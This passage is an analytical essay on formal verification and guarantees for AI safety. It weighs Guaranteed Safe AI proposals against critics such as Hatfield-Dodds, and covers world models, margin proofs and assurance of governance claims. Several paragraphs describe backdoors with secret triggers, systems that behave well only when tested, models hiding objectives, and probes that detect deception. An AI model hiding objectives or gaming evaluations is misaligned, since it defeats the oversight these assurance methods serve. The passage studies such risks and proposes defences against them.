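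The guarantee can be no more reliable than the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. They suggest deriving guarantees that account for this uncertainty, and using cautious models that allow for a range of behaviour when nobody can predict it exactly, as with people.

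They argue against relying on tests because a search for failures can miss some. They write that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were. Someone may also have planted a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a secret trigger, and cryptographic methods can make one extremely hard to detect. A sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

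Test results also depend on conditions staying the same. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the binomial formula, "probably" means 63 per cent confidence, and 95 per cent would take about three million miles. Even then, other drivers may begin to treat such cars more aggressively once they are used to them, and the estimated failure rate may no longer apply.

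They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for understanding what you build, but a weaker one for formal proof, since bridge engineers reduced collapses with tested theory and generous safety factors.

The proposal is strongest where people can specify what they want. In one of its examples, translating a program from one language to another, the specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one has no security flaws of certain listed kinds. In the medical example, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, and the world model is "a model of the human body". This only restates the hospital's problem, because nobody can write a formal condition for a precise diagnosis.

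### Objections and replies

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. His first objection is that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, which supports his point.

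He adds that a proof's conclusions are irrelevant if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. That is too strong, because Murray's method, which allows for rounding, lost very few certificates on handwritten digits in single precision. But it certified nothing in half precision, and large models often run at that precision or lower.

Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that they would keep the powerful system contained and have a verifier use the world model to check each plan, program or design it submits. They don't intend to prove anything about the system's billions of weights, and Dalrymple and colleagues say it can stay uninterpretable. This is a good answer for outputs that can be checked, such as a program that comes with a proof that it sorts a list correctly. But nobody has a formal definition of a stop sign, so a classifier's answer of "stop" can't come with a proof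 that the picture shows one. For classifiers, the proof still has to be about the network, so the objection about size still applies.

Hatfield-Dodds's second objection is that with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. Other critics add that a useful model needs detailed data about its starting conditions as well as the right laws, and that nobody is close to having either for a human body or brain.

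Defenders reply that a model can be correct without being precise. It may set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value, and a proof that covers every value below 50 holds whichever one occurs. Researchers in formal methods call such a model a sound over-approximation. If a monitor measures 55 degrees, the assumption has failed and a backup takes over. Defenders also point out that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets others inspect them.

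I find this only half convincing. A written assumption is easier to dispute, but writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true. A monitor can only compare quantities that somebody thought to measure. In the earlier example, the car's monitor detected the low November sun but classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as normal. Over-approximation also has a drawback, because the more possibilities the model allows, the fewer useful actions the verifier can approve, just as a very loose bound on a margin can't certify anything.

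For machines that make DNA, the exact requirement affects both how feasible a proof is and how much protection it gives. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed in a separate paper that such machines should have to prove that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The joint paper with Dalrymple gives a narrower example, machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A machine could meet that requirement by refusing everything that matches a fixed list, and the proof would cover the matching. This looks achievable, but it offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

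Defining harm is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may track harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Supporters of the programme have since said they don't regard it as a promising route to safe chatbots, and suggest electricity grids and supply chains as better uses.

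They have a stronger reply for physical systems, which is to avoid defining safety in full. The verifier can instead check that the system stays in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover. For a car, this might mean never driving too fast to stop within the stretch of road known to be clear. The car could meet that requirement even when its classifier confuses two signs. It still needs perception to tell which stretch is clear, but that is a much simpler task than identifying objects.

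Critics also say that proofs cover the easy part. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to look for faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The result did not cover the parachute, the dust or a defective transistor. Defenders answer that software free of exploitable faults would still be a major gain, especially once AI systems can find such faults quickly. Both points are right, and they conflict only if someone presents the software proof as proof that the landing will succeed.

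A related objection is that buyers can't tell whether the machine they receive is the one described in the proof. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware can help, though buyers then have to trust the hardware. Buyers of a classifier have the same problem whenever the supplier updates the weights.

Some critics complain that the programme's supporters cite the most powerful AI systems when arguing that it is needed, but well-understood domains such as grids when arguing that it is feasible. The statement about chatbots is a partial admission of this. The programme is still a sensible way to make particular machines and software safer, but it would leave general-purpose language models without a guarantee about most of what they do.

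The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has funded work on these components through its Safeguarded AI programme. Part of the programme funds a language for writing world models that express both probabilities and plain ignorance. Better tools could make world models easier to write and inspect. Critics have said they want a working demonstration before they change their minds, which a modelling language does not yet provide.

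### What nobody can assure yet

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, says that formal and quantitative methods cannot yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. Its listed contributors include Dalrymple and Tegmark, as well as Russell and Bengio, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The statement therefore can't be dismissed as the view of opponents, though contributors may not all agree with every sentence. The later certificates for GPT-2 don't change this assessment, because they cover a small, old model and mostly concern what one part of it attends to.

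Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that tests don't fill this gap either. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents on AI and found that many call for evidence that a system has no hidden objectives or will not escape human control. Developers mostly offer tests of behaviour. But a model that hides an objective during every test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so even a long record can't distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim *fragile*, even if it is true, when the evidence doesn't justify inferring it or when an independent party can't reproduce the check.

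Seth and Sankarapu recommend giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal values. One method that uses this access is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on those values. In experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. These results are promising, but they come from tests on deception that researchers already knew how to label. A new kind of deception could look different inside the model, and they say that such methods can't yet close the gap alone.

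For limits on a classifier's bias or robustness, they consider tests of behaviour sufficient. This is reasonable for an average error rate, where random test cases and a binomial bound are enough. It is doubtful for robustness against an attacker, because strong attacks missed most of the errors planted in the SoundnessBench networks. If a developer hid a trigger in a road-sign classifier, the same attacks could miss it.

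A margin proof does better here because it covers every input in its set, including any that the developer planted. If the trigger is a small mark that the set permits, a sound verifier can't declare the requirement proved, provided the running network matches the mathematical one. Szász and colleagues hid their switches in the order of additions, where the verifiers they tested often missed them. The claim "no hidden objectives" is different because nobody knows which set of inputs and which condition on the outputs would express it.

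### Whether a partial specification is worth having

Hatfield-Dodds and Dalrymple both accept that proofs have a place alongside other methods and that a proof depends on its assumptions. They disagree about how much a proof is worth when its specification captures only part of what people care about.

One argument in favour of proof is that a proved part stays proved, so engineers can spend their remaining effort elsewhere. The proof is useful even if other parts of the system are weak. The main argument against is that people will read more into a proof than it contains. For example, a manager might assume that a proof about MetaRoom's tiny camera shifts covers more than those shifts.

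Tramèr's experiments on handwritten digits suggest that a partial specification can do harm as a training target. Training for stability over too large a set made some networks ignore changes that turned one digit into another. If engineers apply the specification only after training, as one check among several, it can't make the network worse, though it can still mislead them about how good the network is.

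The two sides also differ over what should happen when nobody can show that the specification is adequate. Dalrymple and colleagues say that above some level of risk or capability, developers must supply evidence that justifies high confidence in the system's safety. Hatfield-Dodds also expects whoever offers a proof to convince him that the world model is accurate, so neither side asks the public to show that a system is dangerous. But the position of Dalrymple and colleagues implies that developers who can't supply the evidence shouldn't deploy the system. A critic who thinks nobody can supply it for a general-purpose model must either agree that such models shouldn't be deployed or accept weaker evidence.

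AMLAS deals with this by dividing the work. The team responsible for the learned component explicitly assumes that the safety requirements it was given are correct, and the team responsible for the whole system has to justify that assumption. In the stop sign example, someone at the carmaker has to defend the figure of one miss in 100,000, so the team that proves the margin doesn't have to. The arrangement fails if each team believes that the other has checked whether the limits on brightness and tilt match real roads.

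Assessors from outside the development team can look for such gaps. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a procedure in which these assessors interview everyone involved, from managers to the people affected, and compare the answers with a list of good practices. They tried it on a tool that labels business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and found problems specific to each. They don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to a safer system. For a margin guarantee, though, an interview may be the quickest way to find out whether anyone can explain why ε is 2/255.
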